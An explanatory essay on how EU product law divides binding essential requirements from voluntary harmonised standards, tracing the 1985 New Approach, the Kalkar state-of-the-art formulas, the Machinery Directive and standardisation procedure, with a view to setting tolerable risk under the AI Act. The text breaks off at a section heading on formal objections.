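# Who sets the goal and who sets the means: EU essential requirements, technical standards and catastrophic AI risk

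## The division of labour created in 1985

Many products sold in the European Union, including toys, lifts and power tools, fall under laws that set safety goals and leave the engineering to technical standards. This method dates from 1985 and is still called the New Approach. Legislators write the essential requirements, which are binding results, such as protection against electric shock, and don't specify how to reach them. Standards bodies, mostly private associations of manufacturers, testing laboratories and other interested parties, write the technical detail. A manufacturer who follows the standards can sell throughout the Union on the presumption that the product meets the law.

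The EU revised and extended the method in 2008 through the New Legislative Framework, and in 2024 it based much of its Artificial Intelligence Act on it. Lawmakers had designed the method for goods whose failures engineers had studied for decades, but part of the AI Act concerns large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose AI models. In both settings, some risk remains after every protective measure (the residual risk), and somebody has to decide how much of it to accept. The 1985 texts are much less clear about who makes that decision than about who writes the law and who writes the standards.

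### The deadlock over national product rules

By 1968 the members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, had abolished customs duties on trade with one another, but differences in their product rules still hindered trade. If two countries required different guards on a machine, a manufacturer selling in both had to build two versions and pay for two rounds of tests. *“Traditional” Harmonisation Policy, European Consumer Protection Programmes and the New Approach* (Falke and Joerges, 1991), a study for the European Commission, the Community's executive, points out that many such rules rested on decades of tradition. It was often hard to tell how far a rule was meant to protect people and how far it was meant to protect a home market.

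The Community's founding treaty offered two ways of dealing with diverging national rules. Article 30 banned import quotas and all measures with an equivalent effect, but Article 36 let a state keep a restriction that protected health and life. When a rule was justified on such grounds, the remaining option was a directive under Article 100, a Community law that replaced the national rules with a common one. This required a unanimous vote in the Council of national ministers.

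In May 1969 the Council adopted a programme of 114 directives on industrial products, all due by the end of 1970. By that date it had passed ten. It passed the hundredth in June 1978, and from 1974 onwards it had a backlog of about fifty proposals. In September 1984 it passed a package of fifteen directives that had been waiting for about nine years on average. National standards bodies worked much faster. In 1984 the German institute DIN published 1,418 standards and its British counterpart 609, while the Council passed 16 directives. The Community was not going to catch up, even allowing for Falke and Joerges's warning that the figures are not strictly comparable, since a directive usually covers more ground than a standard and some national standards only take over international ones.

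Much of the trouble came from the content of the directives, most of which read like technical standards. One Commission proposal of 1985 ran to eighty pages on a single fitting in front of the driver's seat of narrow-gauge machinery. The unanimity rule covered a safety law's measurements as well as its aims, so a government could block a directive over a dimension as easily as over a principle. Dimensions fixed in law also had to be amended as technology changed. By the end of 1986 the Commission had issued 74 further directives just to keep the earlier ones up to date.

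In 1978 the Commission tried to relieve ministers of technical detail by proposing a framework law on construction products. The Council would set general rules and the Commission would write the specifications, while a committee of national officials monitored the work. The plan failed because governments did not want to transfer so much power, the European Parliament distrusted the committee, and industry objected to detailed central regulation. The remaining option was to use the standards bodies, which were already writing thousands of technical rules.

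### The Low Voltage Directive of 1973

The electrical sector had already taken this approach. The Low Voltage Directive of 19 February 1973 applies to electrical equipment rated at 50 to 1,000 volts for alternating current or 75 to 1,500 volts for direct current, which includes household appliances, lamps, cables and portable tools. According to the article-by-article account in Falke and Joerges, equipment may go on the market only if it follows good engineering practice in safety matters and, when properly installed, maintained and used, poses no danger to people, domestic animals or property. An annex adds eleven safety objectives in very general terms, for example that equipment must protect against electrical contact and must not reach dangerous temperatures. The annex was a compromise between governments that thought the phrase about good engineering practice was enough and those that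 wanted the objectives spelled out.

The figures come from standards. National authorities must presume that equipment meets the objectives if it complies with standards agreed in CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards. If CENELEC has produced none, the presumption applies to equipment that complies with the published rules of the international electrical bodies. If those don't exist either, it applies to equipment that complies with the safety rules of the country of manufacture, provided that they offer the same safety as the country of destination requires. A manufacturer whose new design fits no standard can still sell it and use an expert report as evidence that it is safe. A government that still finds a product dangerous can restrict it under a safeguard clause, but it must notify the Commission and the other governments and give its reasons.

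The directive contained nearly all the parts of the New Approach twelve years earlier. But for a long time many government and Commission officials regarded it as a mistake not to be repeated, and there were reasons to think electricity was a special case. The industry had needed common rules from the start because appliances from different makers must work on the same supply network, and nobody can see or smell whether a wire is live. Decades of international work had produced wide agreement among specialists. In 1986 CENELEC had 501 European standards and similar documents, while CEN, which covers most other industries, had 159. Falke and Joerges concluded that the experience with electricity would only partly carry over to other industries.

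### Cassis de Dijon and its limits

The next push came from a court case about a liqueur. In 1976 Rewe-Zentral, a trading company in Cologne, asked to import Cassis de Dijon from France. The drink contains 15 to 20 per cent alcohol, and German law required at least 25 per cent in a fruit liqueur, so the authorities replied that Rewe could import it but not sell it. The German government defended the minimum partly on health grounds, arguing that weak spirits could create a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. The Court of Justice (1979) rejected the defence. It noted that German shops already sold a wide range of weaker drinks and that people commonly diluted the stronger ones, and it found that a label showing the origin and alcohol content would protect buyers from unfair dealing.

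This case established a general rule. Where there is no common legislation, a state may apply its own product rules to imports only as far as necessary to satisfy what the Court of Justice called mandatory requirements, including public health, fair trading and consumer protection. Otherwise, a drink lawfully made and marketed in one member state may enter the others. The German government had warned that this would make the least demanding country's rules the rules for all, and that in an extreme case one state could legislate for the whole Community without the others knowing.

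In 1980 the Commission announced that, in light of the judgment, it would challenge unjustified national rules in court and save its legislative effort for the rules that survived the Court's test. Falke and Joerges think that the Commission read the case too broadly, and that the German fear had not come true when they wrote, because the Court left states considerable room to protect health. Still, the judgment reduced the legislative work, since rules about the strength of liqueurs no longer needed a directive, although rules with a real safety purpose did.

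A later case about woodworking machines shows the limit of mutual recognition, which presupposes that two countries provide equivalent safety. French law was based on the idea that a machine must protect its users against their own mistakes, while German practice relied more on training workers to handle whatever went wrong. The Commission sued France for keeping out machines built on the German approach, which it considered equally safe. It lost in January 1986 because it had not shown that these machines gave users in France the same protection. Even accident statistics showing no difference would not have proved this, since workers in the two countries were trained differently. Because nobody could establish equivalence, only common legislation could set the level of protection a machine had to offer.

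### The Council Resolution of 7 May 1985

The Council of the European Communities, in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (1985), approved an outline that the Commission had put forward that January. The Resolution bound no manufacturer. It gave the Commission principles and a model for drafting directives, each of which would cover a wide family of products or a type of risk and so put a stop to the stream of separate technical laws. The four principles are these:

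1. Community legislation confines itself to the essential safety requirements, or other requirements in the general interest, that products must meet in order to move freely.
2. Standards organisations draw up the technical specifications, with an eye to the current stage of technology.
3. The specifications remain voluntary.
4. National authorities must nonetheless presume that a product made to harmonised standards meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer who departs from the standards has to prove that the product meets them.

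Today, a harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Resolution named CEN and CENELEC as the competent bodies. EU-OSHA's *European standards*, a summary by the EU's agency for safety at work, lists a third, ETSI, which covers telecommunications. The presumption applies to a standard once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

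The third and fourth principles are in tension. Nobody has to use a standard, but anyone who does can point to it when an authority asks questions, and anyone who does not must build a case from the beginning. CEN's *The 'New Approach'*, the organisation's own explanation of the system, puts that burden on the person who affixes the CE marking, normally the manufacturer or the importer. By putting these two letters on the product or its packaging, that person declares that the product meets the applicable requirements. The first New Approach directives introduced a common mark in 1987 and 1988, shortly after the Resolution, and in 1989 the Commission set out a general scheme for testing and certification with the CE marking as its visible sign.

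The model directive shows how the Council of the European Communities expected the parts to work together. After defining the products and hazards it covers, it lays down a general clause that a product may go on the market only if it does not endanger people, domestic animals or goods when properly used. The essential safety requirements then spell out what that clause demands, and only the Council can amend them, by a new directive. Member states must admit products that conform. They may make spot checks on the market, but as a rule they may not demand a check in advance. Depending on the hazard, a manufacturer may prove conformity with a certificate or test result from an independent body or with its own declaration. A manufacturer that has followed no standard, perhaps because the product is new, needs an attestation from an independent body.

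Two procedures guard against bad standards. First, a government or the Commission can object that a standard falls short of the essential requirements. A committee of national representatives then gives an urgent opinion, and the Commission decides whether the standard stays on the published list. Second, a safeguard clause like the one in the Low Voltage Directive requires an authority that finds a dangerous product to act against it, even if its paperwork is in order. The authority must then report whether the product failed the requirements without following any standard, the manufacturer misapplied a standard, or the standard itself was deficient.

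The Council considered reference to standards suitable only where legislators could distinguish essential requirements from manufacturing specifications. The method would make little sense where the authorities could protect the public only by writing many specifications into the law. The field also had to be one that standards covered or could cover. On these grounds the Council gave product safety priority over the protection of health, and suggested starting with engineering products and building materials.

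### Requirements that work without standards

Under a note in the model directive, the essential requirements must be precise enough to create obligations that the authorities can enforce. The Council of the European Communities added that certification bodies should be able to certify products against them "straight away", "in the absence of standards". This follows from the voluntary status of standards. If an inspector could not judge a product without consulting the standard, the standard would in effect be mandatory, and a manufacturer with a better idea would have nothing to measure it against.

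The Low Voltage Directive, the supposed model, does poorly by this test. German commentators cited by Falke and Joerges found that its general objectives were usable in practice only together with the standards. So the Council was asking for more than the directive had achieved, and it met resistance at once. The economist Jacques Pelkmans called the addition "de dood in de pot", a Dutch expression for something that kills the whole enterprise. Requirements detailed enough for a certifier to apply unaided would bring back the long technical directives that the ministers wanted to escape. A committee of the European Parliament wanted the sentence deleted.

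Lord Cockfield, the commissioner in charge of the internal market, defended it, replying that standards would not be voluntary unless manufacturers had a real choice between following the standard and obtaining a certificate based on the law. He did not expect very detailed requirements to result, because the testing bodies had long experience and would interpret a clearly stated level of safety correctly. Falke and Joerges thought that his answer made the legal position plain and seemed to dodge the issue. They had a point, because although an experienced examiner can apply a level of safety that the law states clearly, an examiner who has to fill a gap in the law is setting the level.

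### Three decisions inside a safety rule

Any safety rule contains three decisions, though a single line of text may hold all of them: which harm to prevent, how much risk may remain once the protective measures are in place (the tolerable-risk level), and which technical means to use.

The air tank on a garage compressor is a simple pressure vessel. The obvious harm is that it may burst and throw metal at anyone nearby. The technical means of guarding against this are the grade of steel, the plate thickness, the welding method and the relief valve. They cannot rule out a burst, because steel varies from batch to batch, welds have flaws, rust thins the wall and valves stick. Thicker plate and closer inspection make a burst less likely but the tank more expensive, so somebody has to decide how far to reduce the risk.

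The answer can be expressed as a margin, the ratio of the pressure at which the tank would fail to the highest pressure it should meet in use. Suppose that one designer works to a margin of two and another to a margin of four. Both want to prevent the same harm, and they may well use the same steel and the same weld, but over many thousands of tanks and many years, the first designer's tanks will burst more often. Engineers can estimate how much safety the larger margin adds, but their calculations do not settle whether it is worth the money, or whether the mechanic next to the tank ought to bear the extra risk of the smaller one.

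Under the four principles, legislators choose which harms to prevent and standards bodies choose the technical means. The principles do not expressly provide for the margin, which looks like a technical specification because it is a number in a table, but also determines how much protection the law delivers. The general clause does not help much. Read literally, a ban on products that endanger people would rule out every pressure vessel, so whoever applies it must have some threshold in mind.

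In its 1985 Resolution, the Council of the European Communities insisted that public authorities remain responsible for safety, and that harmonisation must not lower "existing and justified levels of protection" in the member states. Those levels differed, but the Resolution contains no method for choosing among them. This is probably because the ministers had agreed in July 1984, in a text annexed to the Resolution, that the member states' safety objectives were equally valid in principle, even where their techniques differed. If countries disagree only about technique, they don't need to negotiate a level of risk. In the woodworking case, decided eight months after the Resolution, the central disagreement went deeper than technique, because France and Germany differed over how much of the danger to leave to the worker's skill.

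The same problem had already appeared with electrical goods. Falke and Joerges report expert estimates from 1983 that about a third of the harmonised standards contained national deviations because some countries' laws required a different level of safety. CENELEC's specialists had agreed on the engineering but then ran into disagreement about risk. German officials responded by checking the content of each new standard before it was published in Germany. Their legal basis was the safeguard clause, although it was meant for dangerous products, not draft standards. The Commission preferred such conflicts to be resolved informally, either by dropping the national deviation or by writing it into the standard.

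The German lawyer E. Röhling had raised the objection of principle in 1972, before the Low Voltage Directive became law. He argued that when legislators set only vague, undisputed objectives, the standards bodies alone decide how much hazard the public will face. He also argued that business interests dominated those bodies, that the public had no effective control over them, and that the arrangement further weakened national parliaments' already weak hold over their ministers in the Council.

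Under the 1985 system, public bodies keep the final legal authority. Only the essential requirements are binding, manufacturers can meet them without following the standards, and governments can challenge a product or standard that falls short. In practice, public bodies seldom exercise this authority. According to industry figures from the early 1980s, harmonised standards existed for over 90 per cent of low-voltage turnover. When goods follow those standards, the public is exposed to the level of risk the standards allow until an authority objects. To object, an authority needs its own benchmark, and it cannot get one from an essential requirement that identifies a harm but sets no level of risk.

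The enforceability test can close this gap if drafters take it seriously. When no standard is available, a certifier who must pass or fail an air tank needs the law to specify how strong the tank must be. The first directive under the New Approach, on simple pressure vessels, went a long way in that direction. In its explanatory statement of 1986, the Commission argued that the Community's own institutions should settle "differences of principle" about safety, because otherwise the same disputes would reappear in the standards committees. The directive of 1987 therefore fixed the characteristics of the materials in detail and added binding provisions on design, loading capacity, manufacture and putting into service. Members of the European Parliament complained that it still resembled the outdated method. The complaint was fair from their point of view, because legislators had kept more of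 the decision about risk for themselves by putting a lot of engineering detail into the text.

By contrast, when the Commission returned to construction products in a 1987 proposal under the New Approach, it set essential requirements, such as stability and fire safety, for the finished building rather than for individual products like beams or insulation. It acknowledged that an approved body generally could not presume that a product met the law just from examining it. Because few relevant European standards existed, the proposal called on approval bodies authorised by the member states to issue a "European technical approval" for each product, based on common guidelines. Falke and Joerges took the variety of these early texts as confirmation that nobody could apply the model directive as it stood. Drafters would have to decide each time where to draw the line between requirement and specification,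 depending on the available standards, the existing rules, the nature of the risk and the likely users of the product.

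## State of the art as the link between law and standards

Dimensions fixed in law go out of date, which is why the Commission spent so much of the 1970s and 1980s amending its own directives. Legislators can avoid this problem by instead requiring whatever level of protection technology has reached, usually called the state of the art. Such a law can require more of a manufacturer today than it did ten years ago without being amended. But somebody then has to determine what that level is, and the exact wording of the law matters a great deal when nobody yet knows how to make a dangerous activity safe enough. The best-known analysis of such wording comes from a German dispute over a nuclear reactor.

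### Three formulas in the Kalkar decision

In December 1972 the German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution against damage that was necessary in the light of existing science and technology, but it did not list those precautions. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for this kind of reactor and referred the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

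The judges held that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear energy at all, because the decision affected citizens' lives so deeply. Once it had decided, parliament could use open terms, without defining every kind of risk or declaring that it accepted the risks of the breeder. The judges acknowledged that open terms leave the administrative authorities, and the courts if someone sues, to make the law precise and keep it up to date. They described three open formulas that legislators use, each more demanding than the one before.

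The mildest formula refers to the "generally recognised rules of technology". To apply it, an authority only has to find out what most practising technicians think. The German legal scholar Peter Marburger explains in his lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981) that the formula refers to methods proven in practice. Its weakness is that majority opinion lags behind new technology, though this does not always matter. *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik* (Heselhaus, 2023), a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, gives the example of structural calculations for buildings. Buildings have always had to stand up, so improvements are welcome but seldom urgent.

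The second formula is the "state of the art", in German *Stand der Technik*. A technique can qualify without being generally recognised or having a long record in practice. According to Marburger, the formula covers solutions that draw on the latest findings and control a hazard especially well. Industry need not have adopted them yet, but trials must have shown that they are likely to work. This removes much of the delay but makes the facts harder for authorities and courts to establish.

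The Atomic Energy Act used the third formula, the "state of science and technology". This formula extends to research that nobody has yet turned into working equipment, and to disciplines outside engineering. In principle, a lone dissenter's findings count as much as the prevailing view. Marburger would sensibly limit this to hypotheses that have survived experimental testing. Without that limit, the strictest formula would rest on the least reliable knowledge and might allow more risk than the other two.

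### When the necessary precaution does not exist

Under the first two formulas, an authority looks at what engineers can do and requires the applicant to do it. Under the third, it starts from the harm and asks which precautions the newest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, and only then whether engineers can provide them. Heselhaus quotes the Kalkar judges' conclusion that the authority must refuse the licence if a necessary precaution is not yet technically possible. The applicant may then have to wait until somebody develops it.

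The Federal Constitutional Court did not demand absolute safety, however. The Act ruled out any acceptance of actual damage, but it allowed a licence even where nobody could exclude future damage with complete certainty. *Constitution and laws*, from Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), says a licence is permissible only if the hazard can be "practically ruled out" according to the state of science and technology. Any uncertainty beyond that point comes from the limits of human knowledge, and the public has to live with it. The court also required accidents to be less likely the more serious their consequences would be.

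Heselhaus sees some tension between the rule about refusal and the acceptance of residual risk, and reads the second as qualifying the first. The two can be reconciled. To get a licence, an applicant must take every precaution needed to practically rule out the accident, but may then go ahead despite the slight chance that remains. The decision therefore depends on how unlikely an accident must be to count as practically ruled out.

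Marburger argues that only a value judgement, not a scientific finding, can settle whether danger begins at an accident probability of one in 100,000 per plant per year, one in a million or one in ten million. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court assigned this judgement to the executive, which it thought better equipped than parliament to reassess risks as knowledge changed. The court considered rigid figures in a statute a step backwards for safety, whereas an open formula gave "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". Heselhaus recounts that the Federal Administrative Court's later Wyhl decision left the nuclear licensing authority a margin of judgement in both investigating and evaluating risks.

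Commentators also disagree about whether cost should limit the duty to take precautions. Taken literally, the Kalkar judgment excludes cost, because it limits the duty only by human knowledge. Marburger thinks this cannot be right, because almost any installation can be made safer with more money, so the duty would never end. He would end it where an accident is already improbable enough and the expense would be grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. Heselhaus agrees that the third formula ignores whether a precaution is affordable, but points out that parliament has weighed the cost beforehand. Parliament may impose such a strict formula only where the danger outweighs the operators' economic objections, and German law reserves it for fields such as nuclear energy, the release of genetically modified organisms and medicine. Marburger also disregards cost where there is clearly a danger,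 so the two positions are closer than they seem. His argument applies to cases bordering on clear danger, where a licensing authority has to make its hardest decisions.

Marburger reports that critics of the open formulas objected to leaving the limit of acceptable risk to officials and judges who were not equipped to set it. They also objected that the formulas left investors in large projects without legal certainty. Another German lawyer, Rudolf Lukes, proposed expert committees whose decisions would have the force of law, perhaps as specialist parliaments below the main one. That version would have required a constitutional amendment. Marburger took the critics' complaint seriously and conceded that the number of such clauses in German safety law could look like legislators avoiding their political responsibility.

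The formulas also left out technical details that committees of engineers were already supplying. A statement that a concrete ceiling must follow accepted rules does not help an engineer check whether it will hold. As Marburger says, the engineer needs the thickness, the concrete mix and the arrangement of the steel. Those details come from bodies such as the standards institute DIN. Where no legal provision makes their documents binding, a court can use them as evidence of the current state of technology but is free to find that technology has advanced beyond them.

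### The definition in EN 45020

European product laws often refer to the state of the art without defining it. EN 45020, the standards bodies' common vocabulary and the European edition of an international guide, defines it as the level that technical capability has reached at a given time, judged by the relevant "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience".

The word "consolidated" means that a promising laboratory result does not qualify until others have confirmed it and engineers have some experience with it. The Commission reused the definition in a draft request for standards on artificial intelligence. The draft, quoted in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), adds that the state of the art need not include research that is still experimental or technologically immature. This definition falls well short of the third Kalkar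 formula. It resembles the second in that it does not require most practitioners to have adopted a technique, but its emphasis on experience moves it towards the first. A German lawyer and a European standards committee may therefore use "state of the art" for different levels of protection.

EN 45020 has a separate term, "acknowledged rule of technology", for a technical provision that a majority of representative experts accept as reflecting the state of the art. According to a note to the definition, a document is presumed to be such a rule at the time of its approval if the interested parties prepared it through consultation and consensus. A standard can serve as evidence of the state of the art because the committee's procedure gives reason to believe that the text matches what experts know, and that reason is strongest on the day of approval.

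This risks being circular. If the law requires the state of the art, and the best evidence of the state of the art is the standard, then the committee that writes it can hardly get the level wrong. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, two legal scholars in Australia, find it unclear whether standards are supposed to follow the state of the art or determine it, and whether the phrase calls for the most protective feasible measure. For medical devices, where a separate duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" applies, they think the phrase means something closer to current good industry practice.

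Whether "state of the art" means good practice or the best available can make a large difference to safety. Suppose the guard most manufacturers fit prevents 90 per cent of accidents and the best guard on the market prevents 99 per cent. Ten times as many accidents would then remain under the first reading as under the second. The wording of EN 45020 allows both readings, so whoever chooses between them sets the level of tolerable risk.

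Heselhaus would interpret "state of the art" according to the purpose of each provision. In this view, the phrase's meaning depends on the rule it serves and can vary even within one law. The EU's medical device regulation, for example, applies it to software development in one place and to the evaluation of clinical care in another. The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines the term differently again, placing it at the forefront of research.

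### The Machinery Directive and its guides

The clearest use of the phrase is in the Machinery Directive of 2006, which covers equipment from woodworking saws to industrial presses. Annex I sets out the essential requirements. One of its opening general principles states that the requirements are mandatory, but that the state of the art may make it impossible to meet their objectives. In that case, the manufacturer must design and build the machine, as far as possible, "with the purpose of approaching these objectives". The regulation adopted in 2023 to replace the directive keeps this principle.

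The drafters needed this principle because the directive would otherwise in effect ban many useful machines. The objective is to keep people away from moving parts, for example, but a circular saw cannot cut wood if its blade is fully enclosed. The manufacturer has to enclose as much of the blade as the work allows, which leaves the user with some exposure.

The directive does not define the state of the art, but its preamble links the phrase to economic as well as technical requirements. According to the Commission's guide to the directive, which builds on this, a manufacturer must use the most effective technical means available at the time for a reasonable cost. What is reasonable depends on the total cost of that type of machine and on how much risk needs to be removed. Manufacturers do not have to use a solution that is still at the research stage or not generally available on the market,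 but they must adopt a better solution once it becomes available at a reasonable cost. A fall in price can therefore raise the legal duty without any new invention.

This puts the Machinery Directive close to the second Kalkar formula, at least on Heselhaus's description of it as techniques that a business can use in practice on economically acceptable terms. German courts have nevertheless given cost little weight when health is at stake, even outside nuclear law. In a 2015 case that Heselhaus discusses, the Federal Administrative Court upheld precautions at livestock-fattening units even though the units might no longer be profitable. The operator could move them, and comparable new units would face the same requirements.

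The machinery guide follows the reasoning of EN 45020 on standards. Under the guide, a harmonised standard is a good indication of the state of the art at the time it is adopted, because the interested parties agree on it by consensus. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers who choose another technical solution must still achieve at least the same level of safety.

The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules (last revised in 2022), says legislators don't have to keep updating essential requirements because authorities judge a product by the technical know-how that exists when it goes on the market. It also says that a harmonised standard never replaces the essential requirements, and that a manufacturer who follows one is still responsible for assessing the product's risks. It has no cost test as detailed as the one in the machinery guide. Neither guide is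 legally binding, so a court could reject the test of reasonable cost, which is the Commission's reading of the law.

### Raising the duty and excusing the shortfall

In the Machinery Directive, the phrase "state of the art" both raises and limits the manufacturer's duty. The duty rises as technology improves, which reduces residual risk over time: a design that was good enough when first sold may become inadequate for new machines of the same type. But the manufacturer does not have to do what nobody can yet do at a reasonable cost, and may sell the machine with the risk that currently remains.

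Heselhaus stresses the first effect and objects to calling such clauses "flexible", arguing that legislators use them only to strengthen protection. That fairly describes clauses that require factories to keep reducing emissions, but it does not quite fit the Machinery Directive, where the same words can also excuse manufacturers for falling short of the requirements.

The machinery principle differs most from Kalkar when no adequate precaution exists. The applicant under the Atomic Energy Act had to wait, whereas a machinery manufacturer comes as close to the objective as current technology allows and may then sell. The difference is defensible for a saw, because an accident injures one person, who usually knows that the blade is dangerous, and experience with earlier models shows roughly how often accidents happen. Another article of the directive limits the excuse by barring machinery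 that endangers people when they install, maintain and use it properly. An authority could rely on that article against a machine that was as safe as anyone could make it and still far too dangerous. The state of the art would not help the authority decide how much danger is too much, because it only indicates how far manufacturers can reduce a risk.

Who makes the first judgement also differs. At Kalkar, a public authority had to be satisfied before construction could begin. Most machines need no licence, so the manufacturer decides whether a better guard is available, whether its price is reasonable and how close to the objective the machine must come. An authority may examine that decision later, if it inspects the machine or somebody is hurt.

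The excuse also means that the duty can stay the same in an industry that does little safety research, because the state of the art does not advance unless some firm develops a better guard. One firm that sells a better guard at a moderate price can raise the duty for all its competitors, but the principle does not oblige any firm to be the first. A Kalkar-type rule pressures applicants to find the missing precaution, because they cannot get a licence without it.

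### A guard standard over ten years

An invented example shows how a fixed standard can fall behind a duty that changes with the state of the art. A committee writes a standard for a cutting machine that sells for €20,000, requiring a hinged guard with a switch that cuts the power when the operator lifts it. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, machines built to the standard benefit from the presumption of conformity. At this point, sensors that stop the blade when a hand comes near exist only in laboratories, so the standard matches the state of the art.

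In the fourth year two firms begin to sell the sensor for €6,000. This would add almost a third to the price of the machine, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that the cost is too high. By the sixth year the price has fallen to €400 and most competitors routinely fit the sensor. Under the Commission's reading of the directive, the legal duty has become stricter. A manufacturer still producing the old design must change it, although the guide allows time to redesign the machine and alter the production line. Machines sold in earlier years are unaffected, since the manufacturer only had to meet the state of the art at the time.

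Meanwhile the standard still describes the hinged guard. The committee starts a revision in the seventh year and finishes it in the ninth. The Commission then publishes the new standard's reference and allows a year's overlap, so the old standard stops giving a presumption of conformity in the tenth year. For about four years, a manufacturer can build a machine that is behind the state of the art and still point to a standard the Commission has endorsed.

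An authority can still rebut the presumption, but it has to take the initiative and prove that the sensor is effective, common and affordable. A competitor with an unusual design has to prove that its design complies, judged by today's state of the art. During these four years, the firm that follows the outdated standard is therefore in the stronger legal position.

The delay causes additional injuries. Suppose that manufacturers sell 5,000 machines a year to the old standard during the four years and that each machine runs for fifteen years, giving 300,000 machine-years of use. If the hinged guard allows one serious hand injury per 10,000 machine-years and the sensor allows one per 50,000, the old design leads to about thirty injuries and the new one to about six. The difference of about twenty-four injuries results from the time it took to revise the standard, and no legislator or committee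 decided that those injuries were acceptable.

Any system that writes down its technical rules will lag behind technology to some extent. Heselhaus explains that an open clause can follow technology without delay because an authority applies it afresh in each case, while a standard reflects the technology of its time until a committee formally changes it. In the environmental laws covered by the Swiss opinion, a standard therefore usually serves as a minimum, and the authority issuing a permit has to find out what has changed since the standard was adopted. The New Approach has the same open clause in its essential requirements, but most products need no permit, so there is no fixed point at which anyone checks for such changes. This gives manufacturers certainty, since they can plan production around a stable text. However, it also means that how fast a standards committee works helps determine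 how much risk the users of new machines bear.

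## How a standard gains legal force

A finished standard is still a private document and gains legal force only when the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Several groups read the text before then, and each has some chance to notice that the committee has settled a political question along with the technical ones.

In 2008 the EU adopted model provisions on the presumption of conformity and on objections to standards, for legislators to copy into product laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) then brought the procedure together in a single law, which is still in force with amendments.

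Suppose EU law prohibits electric room heaters from reaching dangerous temperatures, and a standards committee allows their metal surfaces to reach 60°C. An adult who pulls away within a second won't be burned, but a toddler may hold on longer and be burned. The committee's choice of limit therefore determines whether the law protects toddlers.

### Request and acceptance

The Commission first drafts a standardisation request, which sets out what the standard must contain and when it is due. It consults the standardisation organisations, specialists in the sector, and EU-funded groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. A committee of national governments then votes on the draft, and a qualified majority against it can stop it.

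Intervening is easiest at this stage because nobody has written anything yet. A government or consumer group could ask the Commission to state that the heater standard must protect small children. Under Article 10 of the Regulation, standards must take account of the policy objectives "clearly stated" in the request, so a sentence about children would bind the committee. The difficulty is that nobody has proposed 60°C yet, so someone has to guess that the question will come up.

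Legislators could have answered the question even earlier, in the product law itself. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble to the Regulation that essential requirements should be "precisely defined" so that the standardisation organisations do not misinterpret them. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and the Regulation has no procedure for sending a vague requirement back to the legislators.

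The organisation that receives a request has one month to accept or refuse it. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may vote on whether to accept a request and on whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. This mainly affected ETSI, where companies take part directly, because CEN and CENELEC already worked through national bodies. The national representatives could refuse a request on the ground that it leaves them a political decision. But refusal also halts the engineering work, and under some laws it allows the Commission to adopt common specifications of its own.

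### Drafting and public enquiry

A technical committee writes the draft, usually through a smaller working group. National standards bodies nominate the experts, many of whom work for manufacturers or testing laboratories. These experts are best placed to see what is at stake, because they hear the argument between those who want 50°C and those who want 60°C, but they are also the most likely to regard the choice as an ordinary technical compromise.

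A consumer representative who takes part in the drafting can press for the lower figure. Article 5 obliges the European organisations to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of consumer groups, small firms and others with a stake, but the European Parliament and Council added in the preamble that this does not entail a right to vote. The EU also has some financial leverage, because as a rule it pays its lump-sum grants for drafting only if the organisation meets the deadline and gives small firms, consumers and other interests appropriate representation. An organisation can meet both conditions and still reject everything the consumer representative proposes.

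Safety inspectors may also take part. Article 7 requires member states to encourage this "where appropriate" because, according to the preamble, authorities that join early should have less cause to object to the finished standard. An inspector who has investigated burns could bring accident records to the committee, but only if the authority can release someone for meetings that may continue for years.

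Outsiders often find this stage hard to follow. The European Ombudsman raised this problem in connection with the AI Act in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026).

The draft next goes to public enquiry, when national bodies circulate it, collect comments and send in a national position. Anybody who obtains the draft can now object to the 60°C limit, but they must first find the figure in a long technical document and work out that it assumes a quick withdrawal of the hand. A standards body must reply within three months to comments from the Commission or another standards body, and take due account of them, but the Regulation has no equivalent rule for comments from the public. A parent's best route is to persuade the national body to adopt the objection as its own.

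### National votes, consultants and the annex

After the comments have been dealt with, the national bodies vote on the final text. CEN and CENELEC weight the votes by population. They have members in 34 countries, so bodies from outside the EU, including Britain's, vote on standards that support EU law. A national body that considers 60°C too hot can vote against the standard, but if it loses, it must still withdraw any conflicting standard of its own. Governments have no vote, so a health ministry that dislikes the limit can only lobby its national body, which in many countries is a private association.

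Article 10 requires the Commission, together with the standardisation organisations, to assess whether the text complies with the original request. The Commission relies on outside specialists, known as harmonised standards consultants, for the detailed reading. The firm EY has supplied these consultants under contract since 2018, and they comment on successive drafts as well as the final version. The formal record of the assessment can be very short. In a December 2025 decision on radio equipment, the Commission stated in one sentence that it had carried out the assessment with ETSI (European Commission, 2025).

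A consultant can readily report that the heater standard lacks a test method or that a clause is ambiguous, but judging the 60°C limit is harder. If the request mentions small children, the consultant can compare the limit with medical data on burns and find that it is too high. If neither the law nor the request specifies whom to protect, the consultant has no basis for judging the limit. A conscientious consultant would refer the question to Commission officials, who at least hold public office.

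Every harmonised standard also has an annex, usually labelled ZA or ZZ, that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. A manufacturer gets the presumption of conformity only for the requirements listed there. For an outsider, the annex is the most useful page in the document because it helps show where the committee set a level of protection. If the annex matches a vague requirement, such as avoiding dangerous temperatures, to a clause with a precise number, the committee has probably made that choice. The annex does not record which other numbers the committee considered or how many burns it expected at the one it chose.

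### Citation and formal objection

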